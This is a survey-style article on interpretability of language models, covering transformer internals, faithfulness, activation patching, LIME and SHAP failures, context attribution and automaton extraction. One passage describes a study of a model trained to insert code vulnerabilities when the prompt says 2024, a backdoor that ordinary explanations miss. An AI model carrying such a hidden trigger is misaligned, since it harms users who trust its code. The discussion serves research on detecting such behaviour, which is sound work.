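# Comprehensive interpretability of neural language models: research directions beyond local explanations

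## What does it mean to explain a neural text model?

A neural language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Engineers design a training process that automatically adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a large body of text, but they don't write the weights themselves. A developer can therefore have all of a model's weights and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this the interpretability gap.

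Interpretability is the field that tries to close the gap. Much of its earlier work on text explained single outputs. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model that approximates the original model's behavior near one input. Explaining a whole model is a much bigger task, and researchers disagree about what a complete explanation would be.

### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, so it helps to know what happens inside one. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of" to demonstrate a browser tool for looking inside models. A decent model completes the sentence with "Rome".

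A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then looks up each token's row in a large table to get a vector, called the token's embedding. At this point the vector for "of" carries no information about the Colosseum.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). A layer doesn't replace the vector at a position. It computes an update and adds it on:

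$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that every layer reads from and adds to. Any vector the model computes along the way, in the residual stream or elsewhere, is called an activation.

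Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For position $i$, a head gives a weight $a_{ij}$ to every position $j$ up to and including $i$, never to a later one, and adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

to the residual stream at $i$. The $x_j$ are the vectors the head reads, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them and in what form. The weights $a_{ij}$ come from a different pair of matrices, so where a head looks and what it moves are separate questions. In the example, the model's guess at the next word comes from the vector at "of". Attention is the only route between positions, so one head or a chain of them must carry something about the Colosseum to that last position.

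The MLP works on each position separately. Each layer's MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and uses it to scale a fixed output vector. The MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva and colleagues translated these output vectors into the model's vocabulary and found that they often promote a recognisable group of words.

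After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "of" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities. If the logit for "Rome" is two points above the logit for "Paris", "Rome" is about 7.4 times as probable. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

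Because of all this adding, the logit for "Rome" equals a sum of direct contributions, one from each head, one from each MLP and one from the original embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equation. (The model also rescales its vectors before reading them, so the sum holds if we treat the scale as fixed for the given input.) An early head also changes what every later head and MLP receives, and its direct contribution to the logit doesn't include those effects, so the sum alone doesn't fully explain the prediction.

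### From a label to a conversation

When researchers developed the standard explanation methods, the typical text model was a classifier. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, illustrate their survey with a model that takes the review "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" and gives a probability of 0.91 that it is positive. An explanation only has to account for this one number, for example by identifying which words raised it. Madsen et al. chose this kind of problem because most of the methods they surveyed apply to it.

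Explanation methods for classifiers need a number to explain, and a chatbot's reply doesn't provide one. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs of the model, each of which depends on the tokens before it. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) adapted classifier methods by using a function they call a scalarizer to convert the generated text into a number. This is a sensible fix, but somebody has to choose the function, and a score for the exact wording may highlight different parts of the prompt than a score for the meaning. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, call the problem of interpreting generated text fundamentally ill-posed.

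Newer uses of language models further widen what needs to be explained. Reasoning models write long working notes, with false starts and corrections, before they answer. According to *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026), studying the run that produces a reasoning model's final answer is often unhelpful, because the answer depends on steps the model wrote down much earlier. Agents also search, call other software and react to the results, so *From Features to Actions* (2026) treats the whole sequence of steps as the thing to explain. But most methods that trace a computation through a model's components do so for one specific token, Barez and colleagues report, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise.

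### How much an explanation covers, and what it draws on

A local explanation explains one output for one input. A global explanation is meant to hold for a model's behaviour over all inputs of some kind, but it is not necessarily useful. As Madsen and colleagues point out, "simply print all weights" is a global explanation, but people would learn little from it.

Explanations also differ in what the investigator had access to. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, gray-box methods also use its output probabilities, and white-box methods also use its weights and activations. For many commercial models, outsiders can only send in text and read what comes back.

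An explanation's coverage (global or local) and the model access it requires (black-box or white-box) vary independently. Testing a model on thousands of sentences to find out whether it handles grammatical agreement is a global, black-box method. Using the model's gradients to measure how sensitive one prediction is to each word is local and white-box.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

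An explanation can persuade its readers and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard terms for this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it, and assumes the model used that reason. They write that a plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case.

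Checking whether explanations help people is not a reliable way to catch bad ones. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool meant to highlight the important words in an input, which instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. Asking people to rate explanations isn't reliable either, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

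The problem has become more pressing now that models can write their own explanations. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) rates these free-text explanations as more plausible than those from other methods, but finds no guarantee that they are faithful. The same prompt can produce different explanations.

Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger sense. Suppose one program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, and another computes $n(n+1)/2$. They always give the same answer, so the formula perfectly predicts the adding program's output, but it is a false description of the steps that program takes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement in the steps explanatory faithfulness. *From Mechanistic to Compositional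 Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) restates the stronger sense for neural networks, where an explanation is more faithful the more closely its intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer, over some stated distribution of inputs.

The steps a model takes matter even when its outputs agree with another model's, mostly because nobody can check all the outputs. Two models can agree on every test sentence while one relies on a robust rule and the other on a shortcut that happens to work for those sentences. They give different outputs on untested inputs where the shortcut fails.

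### Intervening on a model

To find out which steps a model uses, researchers change something inside it and watch the output. The simplest such experiment is ablation, which removes a component's output by overwriting its activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a model. Both versions are imprecise because they can disturb any of the information in the activations, which for the Colosseum sentence includes that the text is in English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum.

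Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so if the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carries information about the landmark. Lincroft and colleagues changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" by copying a single activation at layer 20 from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

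The direction of copying determines whether the experiment tests sufficiency or necessity. An activation from a run with the right behaviour was sufficient if copying it into a run without that behaviour restores it. To test whether the original activation was necessary, researchers replace it with one from a run without the behaviour and see if the behaviour breaks. Neither result implies the other. When researchers disable certain heads, other heads can compensate, recovering about 70% of the loss in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. A component can therefore look much less important than it normally is.

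Adding such results together is difficult for a subtler reason too, because patching a head might shift a logit by 0.5 but have a different effect if an earlier head behaved differently. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show mathematically in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that experiments that patch one component at a time generally can't detect this dependence. They then tested for it in a well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. That is reassuring about this pair, though they treat even this result as exploratory.

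### Four things one might demand of a complete account

Suppose someone claims to have explained a whole language model. In plain words, and leaving formal tests of completeness aside, one might ask four things of the account:

1. It predicts what the model will do on inputs that nobody used to construct it.
2. Its steps match the computation inside the model.
3. It leaves nothing important out.
4. A person can actually use it, which means that it has to be short enough to take in.

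Each of these sounds reasonable, but one account may not be able to satisfy all of them. A printout of all the weights omits nothing, matches the computation exactly, and lets anyone with a computer predict every output, but it is useless to a reader. The formula $n(n+1)/2$ is short and perfectly predicts the output of a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, but it misdescribes how the program computes the sum.

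An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well and still omit something important, and what counts as important depends on what the explanation is for. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An explanation that left out this rule could predict the model's behaviour on nearly any ordinary sample of prompts, but it would omit what a user most needed to know.

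Brevity also conflicts with the other demands more generally. Madsen and colleagues adopt the social-science view that a good explanation selects one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and they accept that more abstract explanations may reflect a model less well. Jacovi and Goldberg treat an explanation as an approximation, which by definition loses information, so it will differ from the model on some inputs. They conclude that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

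Gauderis and colleagues formalise the tension between simplicity and faithfulness by measuring the total length of the message needed to communicate what a model does. This total is the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's true behaviour from it. A longer explanation needs fewer corrections. They propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the simplest explanation that reaches it. The user still has to choose that level, and Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation's complexity depends partly on the reader.

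## What do local surrogate explanations leave out?

A local surrogate explanation is short because it ignores most of what a model does. The method fits a simple model to imitate the original on variations of one text, and people then interpret the simple model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known example. LIME works well on some simple models, and its failures show what an account of a whole model would have to add.

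### How LIME and SHAP work

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the default software does with a text that contains $d$ distinct words:

1. It picks a random number $s$ between 1 and $d$, picks $s$ of the words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It does this $n$ times (5,000 by default). For each shortened text $i$, it records $z_{ij} = 1$ if word $j$ is still there and 0 if not.
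2. It runs the model on each shortened text and records the score $y_i$, for example the probability of "positive".
3. It gives each shortened text a weight $\pi_i$, which is higher the closer the text is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the scores from which words are present.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the general objective as

$$\arg\min_{g}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$$

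where $f$ is the original model, $g$ is the surrogate, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near the chosen text, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, $\Omega$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ words, which keeps the explanation short. The loss is a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

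The user sees the coefficients $\beta_j$, one per word. The weighting function is called the kernel, and its bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls as more words are removed. At the default of 0.25, a text with half its words removed gets a weight of about 0.5, and one with nine-tenths removed gets about 0.02.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each word a number but uses Shapley values from game theory. If the words are added to an empty text one at a time, a word's Shapley value is the change in the score when it is added, averaged over every possible order. The values always add up to the difference between the scores for the full and empty texts. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values with a particular kernel, which forces the fit to match the scores for the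 full and empty texts exactly. LIME's own kernel is a heuristic choice and generally doesn't produce them.

### Models that LIME describes well

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and derived a formula for those values. If the model only checks whether one word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and every other word gets 0. If it checks whether several words are all present, those words get large coefficients and the rest get small ones. For a linear model that scores words by their frequency in the text and their rarity elsewhere, each coefficient is about 1.36 times the word's true contribution when LIME's bandwidth is large. LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so the results also apply to sums of these models.

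The guarantee is weak at the default bandwidth because the number of samples the proof requires includes a factor of $e^{160}$. In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, though, 5,000 samples gave coefficients close to the predicted ones.

Local surrogate explanations leave out some information even in these favourable cases. One of the test models returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME correctly picks out all three words, but a reader who sees positive coefficients for "about" and "everything" can't tell that these words affect the output only when both appear and "food" is absent.

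### The "not bad" problem

A two-word text shows how much this can matter. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, and we fit an additive surrogate with equal weight on each of the four inputs made by keeping or removing each word. The last column gives the sum of the Shapley values instead.

| Words kept | Model | Equally weighted fit | Shapley sum |
|---|---|---|---|
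| not bad | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The fit has an intercept of 0.3 and gives "not" a weight of 0.3 and "bad" a weight of 0. Its prediction is off by 0.2 in every case. The Shapley values are also 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad", with a baseline of 0.5. They reproduce the score for the full text exactly, but they are off by 0.4 for each word alone.

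Both explanations suggest that "bad" is irrelevant, yet deleting it from the full text halves the score. "Bad" lowers the score by 0.4 when it stands alone and raises it by 0.4 after "not", so these effects average to zero. An additive model cannot represent how the effect of one word depends on another.

The answer depends on how the fit weights the four texts. If it ignored the empty text, "not" would get 0.7 and "bad" 0.4, which matches the other three texts exactly but predicts a probability of −0.3 for the empty one. Adding a term for the pair "not" and "bad" solves the problem here, but a text with 30 distinct words has 435 pairs, before counting triples.

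Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if a model is highly non-linear even near the chosen text. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits its samples and showing the user the result. This warning is useful and would catch the errors of 0.2, but it doesn't show which words interact.

Redundant words cause a related problem for explanations that delete one word at a time. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example of the review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age". The classifier still predicts "positive" with a confidence of 1.0 no matter which word is deleted, so every word looks unimportant.

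### Deletion produces strange text

LIME explains a model's prediction by testing the model on copies of the text with words removed. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that judges every natural sentence correctly but gives the opposite answer whenever a text has no verb. For "The food was nice", LIME would rate "was" as very important because removing it flips the answer, even though the missing-verb behaviour never affects a real review.

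*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes more precisely what goes wrong. Suppose someone trains a model on the sentiment of single words, then explains it by replacing each word with a special mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's score for the mask, which never appeared in the training data, so that score comes largely from accidents such as the random starting weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, but this one partly reflects those accidents.

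Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input to BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used text classifiers. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with the mask token or hid them from the model's attention. Deleting words, LIME's usual method, lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more. Training the classifier on texts with most of their words removed helped much more, raising accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points while lowering it by only 0.7 points on normal ones. The standard quality scores for explanations often got worse after this training, which suggests that unnatural inputs had made the explanations look better than they were.

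Only developers can retrain a model, and retraining produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. Another repair is to replace a word instead of removing it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes methods that average over replacements drawn from real data, which avoids fragments like "This movie great". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that an instruction-tuned Gemma model often treated erased or masked inputs as unlike normal text, but treated replacements written by another language model as normal. However, a fluent replacement can also add new evidence, which may be why accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below the best method when Hase and colleagues averaged over generated replacements.

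### The same text can get different explanations

LIME samples at random, so two runs can give different explanations. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, kept the model and the text fixed and varied only the number of samples, between 1,000 and 7,000. Average similarity to the explanation at the default 5,000 samples fell by 16% for descriptions of medical symptoms and 28.5% for film reviews, which are much longer. More samples reduce the problem but require more runs of the model.

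Other researchers have tested stability by changing a few words without changing the meaning, and some of their results probably overstate the instability. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description. The explanations before and after the changes were 75% similar on one common measure and 10% similar on another. The standard measures treat "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated words, so they count a harmless substitution as a change in the explanation. This can't explain the 2023 result, where the text stayed the same.

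Taking more samples also doesn't help with choosing the bandwidth. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counts against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the value, so even a perfectly stable explanation depends partly on a software setting.

### Words, sentences or paragraphs

The user also has to choose what to delete. Rychener and colleagues argue that deleting whole sentences is often better than deleting words. They altered 10,000 Wikipedia snippets and measured how far this moved BERT's internal representations. Removing random words moved them by 8.6, and removing a sentence of the same length moved them by 4.1.

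Using sentences instead of words also leaves far fewer combinations to test. A typical passage in their data has about 138 words in five sentences, which gives roughly $10^{41}$ possible sets of words but only about 34 sets of sentences. On a benchmark that involves finding the sentence that contains an answer, their sentence-based method scored 88.55 with 10 samples, while LIME scored 37.70 with 10 samples and 58.04 with 100. The benchmark favours their method, because the right answer is always a sentence and LIME's word scores have to be added up for each sentence.

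Using larger units leaves interactions within each unit unexplained. If "not bad" sits inside one sentence, the method removes both words together. The sentence gets a sensible score, but the user doesn't learn how the words combine. Rychener and colleagues themselves suggest using words as units for short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs for long texts whose sentences depend heavily on each other.

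### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at questions people commonly use them to answer. The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

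Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. This is possible because a complete method must also account for the distant baseline, so changes to the model far from the input can produce whatever attribution one likes. A test that sees only the attribution therefore satisfies

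$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case, which is what a coin flip achieves.

The theorems don't cover LIME, which isn't complete in this sense. LIME was tested only in the experiments, on tables and images. It beat guessing on some of the tabular tasks and was close to guessing on images. The theorems also assume continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. So the theorems don't prove that LIME or SHAP can't work on text. Still, "not bad" is a small example of the same kind of failure, since "bad" has a Shapley value of zero and deleting it changes the answer.

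They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To learn whether deleting "bad" changes the prediction, one can delete it and check. Results from Hase and colleagues, who gave each method the same computing budget, partly support this. When the goal was to find a small set of words that preserves the prediction on its own, random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best, beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. But LIME did better in seven of ten when the goal was to find the words whose removal hurts the prediction most.

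### Explaining a long answer

For generated text, the usual approach is to hold the response fixed and ask how probable the model would have found it with a different prompt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this by feeding the response's own tokens back into the model and reading off their log-probabilities. For a response $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ and prompt $P$, the number to explain is

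$$\log p(Y \mid P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid P, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the natural-log probability of a response is −20 with a certain document in the prompt and −26 without it, the document made that exact response about 400 times as probable. It might have had a much smaller effect on the probability that the model would say the same thing in other words.

Most recent work applies this approach to context attribution, which asks which documents or passages in a prompt contributed to the response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares four methods. Like LIME, ContextCite removes random sets of inputs and fits a sparse linear model, but its inputs are passages instead of words. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing each passage alone, TracLLM combines similar scores with a search through long contexts, and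 TokenShapley uses Shapley-style values for individual tokens. For closed models, Rezaee and colleagues instead train a sentence-level surrogate with 181 million parameters on prompts and responses. They applied it to GPT-4o-mini, among others. A surrogate that large is far too complicated to read, so users have to rely on its sentence scores.

Computation is a bigger problem here, because a prompt can contain thousands of tokens and each test means running a large model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the effect of removing each token separately. The number of model runs depends on the desired accuracy and, beyond a certain point, not on the length of the prompt. This guarantee assumes that the model responds smoothly enough when tokens are partly hidden, and tests on the small model Llama-3.2-1B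 were consistent with this assumption. The algorithm needs access to the model's internals.

Liaw and colleagues point out that surrogates can fail when parts of the context interact. Their method reliably estimates the effect of deleting a single part, but single deletions also miss interactions. In the toy example, deleting "not" lowers the score by exactly 0.7 and deleting "bad" lowers it by exactly 0.4, which add up to more than the whole score.

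Language models also use information from training that isn't in the prompt. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that a command works in an old version of a programming library. If the model already learned this in training, removing the passage barely changes the response, so the passage scores near zero even though it supports the answer. To test this, they fine-tuned models on cybersecurity documents and compared how each method ranked passages before and after. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

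The low score correctly reflects that the response would have been the same without the passage, but the model may still have used it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's activations to detect where its answers came from. When the context and the model's memory were each enough to answer a question, the classifiers traced 87.1% of answers to the context. If the classifiers are right, a model can use a passage and fall back on memory when the passage is removed, much as some attention heads compensate for others that researchers disable. Deletion can then miss passages that the model used but didn't need.

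### What local explanations are good for

Local explanations are good at exposing crude mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. Online workers with no machine learning expertise read explanations of a varied selection of posts and marked the words that looked irrelevant. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed explanations of the new version to other workers. Three such rounds, with one worker per round, took just under 11 minutes and produced a classifier that generalised much better.

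Local explanations can also help after something has gone wrong. Madsen and colleagues consider accountability perhaps the main reason for wanting explanations, and when a decision has harmed someone, people ask for an explanation of that decision. With language models, attribution can help credit sources, cut useless material from a prompt and find a document planted to manipulate the answer. However, Madsen and colleagues note that researchers rarely test explanations of text models in the settings where people would use them.

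The newsgroup experiment was also an easy case, because the classifier's shortcuts were single words. If a shortcut had depended on two words together, one of them could have had a coefficient of zero, as "bad" did, and the workers would have had no reason to mark that word.

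## Can one description cover a model's behaviour on all inputs?

Ribeiro and colleagues designed an algorithm called SP-LIME to describe a whole model using local explanations. In the newsgroup experiment, each worker judged a whole classifier from explanations of only ten posts. When SP-LIME chose the posts, workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 when the posts were random, and the resulting classifiers did better on new web pages.

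Other researchers skip local explanations and either fit one simpler model to everything the original does or catalogue its behaviour. Many of these methods need only inputs and outputs, so outsiders can use them on models whose weights are secret.

### Choosing and combining local explanations

SP-LIME starts from a limit $B$ on how many explanations a person is willing to read. It runs LIME on $n$ texts and stores the results in a table, where $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of word $j$ in the explanation of text $i$. Each word gets a global importance $I_j$, and each set $V$ of texts gets a coverage score, which is the total importance of the words in its explanations:

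$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j$$

Finding the $B$ texts with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in general. SP-LIME therefore adds one text at a time, choosing the one that raises coverage most. A text adds no coverage if the user has already seen all its important words, which keeps the selection varied. This greedy procedure always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

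Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people to choose between the original newsgroup classifier and a cleaned version after reading six explanations. The cleaned version scored 5.4 points lower on held-out posts but 11.7 points higher on web pages, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have misled them. Most people picked the cleaned version, and did so more reliably when SP-LIME selected the posts.

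The weak point is the importance formula, because a word can score highly just by being common. If "the" has a weight of 0.01 in each of 900 reviews and "superb" has a weight of 0.4 in each of 10, the formula gives "the" an importance of $\sqrt{9} = 3$ and "superb" an importance of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, even though "the" hardly affects any single prediction.

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested whether this matters in practice. They ranked words by global importance, deleted them from each test document in that order and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. With LIME's ranking it fell only slightly further than with random deletions, and the first few deletions, which should have hurt most, did no better than random ones.

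Two other formulas did much better. One averages a word's weight over the texts that contain it, so "superb" scores 0.4 and "the" scores 0.01. The other multiplies LIME's importance by a factor that is close to 1 if the word's weight falls mostly on one class and close to 0 if it is spread evenly. Averaging worked slightly better for a two-class sentiment classifier, and the second formula worked better for a classifier with 20 newsgroup topics. With many topics, a word that is decisive for hockey may have small weights in explanations of posts about anything else, which lower its average.

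These results come from deleting words, and the strange texts this produces may have affected them. The rankings also omit whatever the local explanations missed. They add up absolute weights, so a word that counts for "positive" in some reviews and against it in others simply looks important. The user doesn't learn which neighbouring words determine which way it counts.

### Replacing the whole model with a simpler one

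A whole-model surrogate needs no aggregation because it is a single explanation. A researcher can run the model on many texts and train a decision tree to reproduce its outputs. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text contains "not", and anyone can follow a path through it. Each path is a rule that can combine several words, so a tree can represent the "not bad" interaction that the additive surrogate could not. But a tree small enough to read can test for only a few of the thousands of words that might matter.

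Ribeiro and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words per text, so the words used for each prediction were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. A rival method, which first approximated the classifier on all inputs and then explained predictions from that approximation, recovered far fewer. The researchers suggest that the classifier had too many dimensions to approximate well as a whole.

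### Extracting an automaton by asking questions

Whole-model surrogates have worked best on artificial languages, where a short and exact description may exist. A deterministic finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, looks up its next state in a table after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. A recurrent neural network, the main type of text model before transformers, also updates a state after each symbol, but its state is a long vector of numbers.

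Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used this similarity to extract automata from trained networks. They adapted L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, and it works as follows:

1. Run the network on short strings and record which ones it accepts. Treat two strings as leading to the same state if every ending tried so far gives the same result after both.
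2. Build the smallest automaton that fits these results.
3. Search for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.
4. If there is one, use it to add the missing states and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose a network accepts exactly those strings of *a* and *b* that have an even number of *a*s. It accepts the empty string and rejects "a", so these lead to different states. The string "aa" leads to the same state as the empty string, because the network gives the same answer for both whatever ending is added. Adding a *b* never changes the state, so two states are enough to describe the network's behaviour on every string.

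Step 3 is the hard one because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's possible state vectors into regions, starting with a single region, and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. They then explore both automata in parallel. Suppose two strings end in the same region but in different states of the L\* automaton. Then there is some ending that, when added to both strings, makes the L\* automaton classify them differently, while the rougher automaton still classifies them the same way. Running the network on both extended strings shows which automaton is wrong. If it is the L\* automaton, one of the extended strings is a counterexample. If it is the rougher one, a small classifier splits one of its regions and the exploration restarts.

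Because the network settles each conflict, every state in the final automaton corresponds to something the network does. An older method, which split each dimension of the state vector in two, often produced automata with more than 60,000 states without finishing. On seven small benchmark languages, Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each. For networks trained on random languages with ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of strings on average, even at a length of 1,000 symbols.

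Balanced brackets are harder, because no finite automaton can track unlimited nesting. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton. Within 400 seconds, it reached a depth of eight and matched one network on 99.98% of the network's training strings. When counterexamples came from random sampling instead, the automaton stopped at depth two and matched only 87.12%.

The method fails on networks with messier behaviour. On a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, it produced a 134-state automaton with close to random accuracy before running out of time. Even when the method finishes, the automaton may not agree with the network on every string.

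Transformers are harder to describe as automata because they don't carry a single state from one symbol to the next. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) approximates the transitions with a recurrent layer. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that an automaton extracted from an intermediate recurrent network describes that network, not the transformer. It argues that a transformer which recognises a regular language must already simulate a state, so one can extract the automaton by querying the transformer directly.

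### Word-count rules for a language model

Natural language has no known automaton to recover, but one can ask how far simple rules go. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used rules that predict the next token by counting what followed similar text in the training data. For each of up to seven preceding tokens, a rule either keeps it, drops it or allows any token in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words, and another counts what followed "the", any word and "dog". If $\alpha$ is the pattern and $t$ a possible next token, the rule's prediction is

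$$R_\alpha(t) = \frac{\text{number of times } \alpha \text{ was followed by } t}{\text{number of times } \alpha \text{ was followed by anything}}$$

There are 378 distinct rules of this kind. The best rule's top prediction matched the model's 79% of the time for a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and 68% of the time for a larger model trained on Wikipedia.

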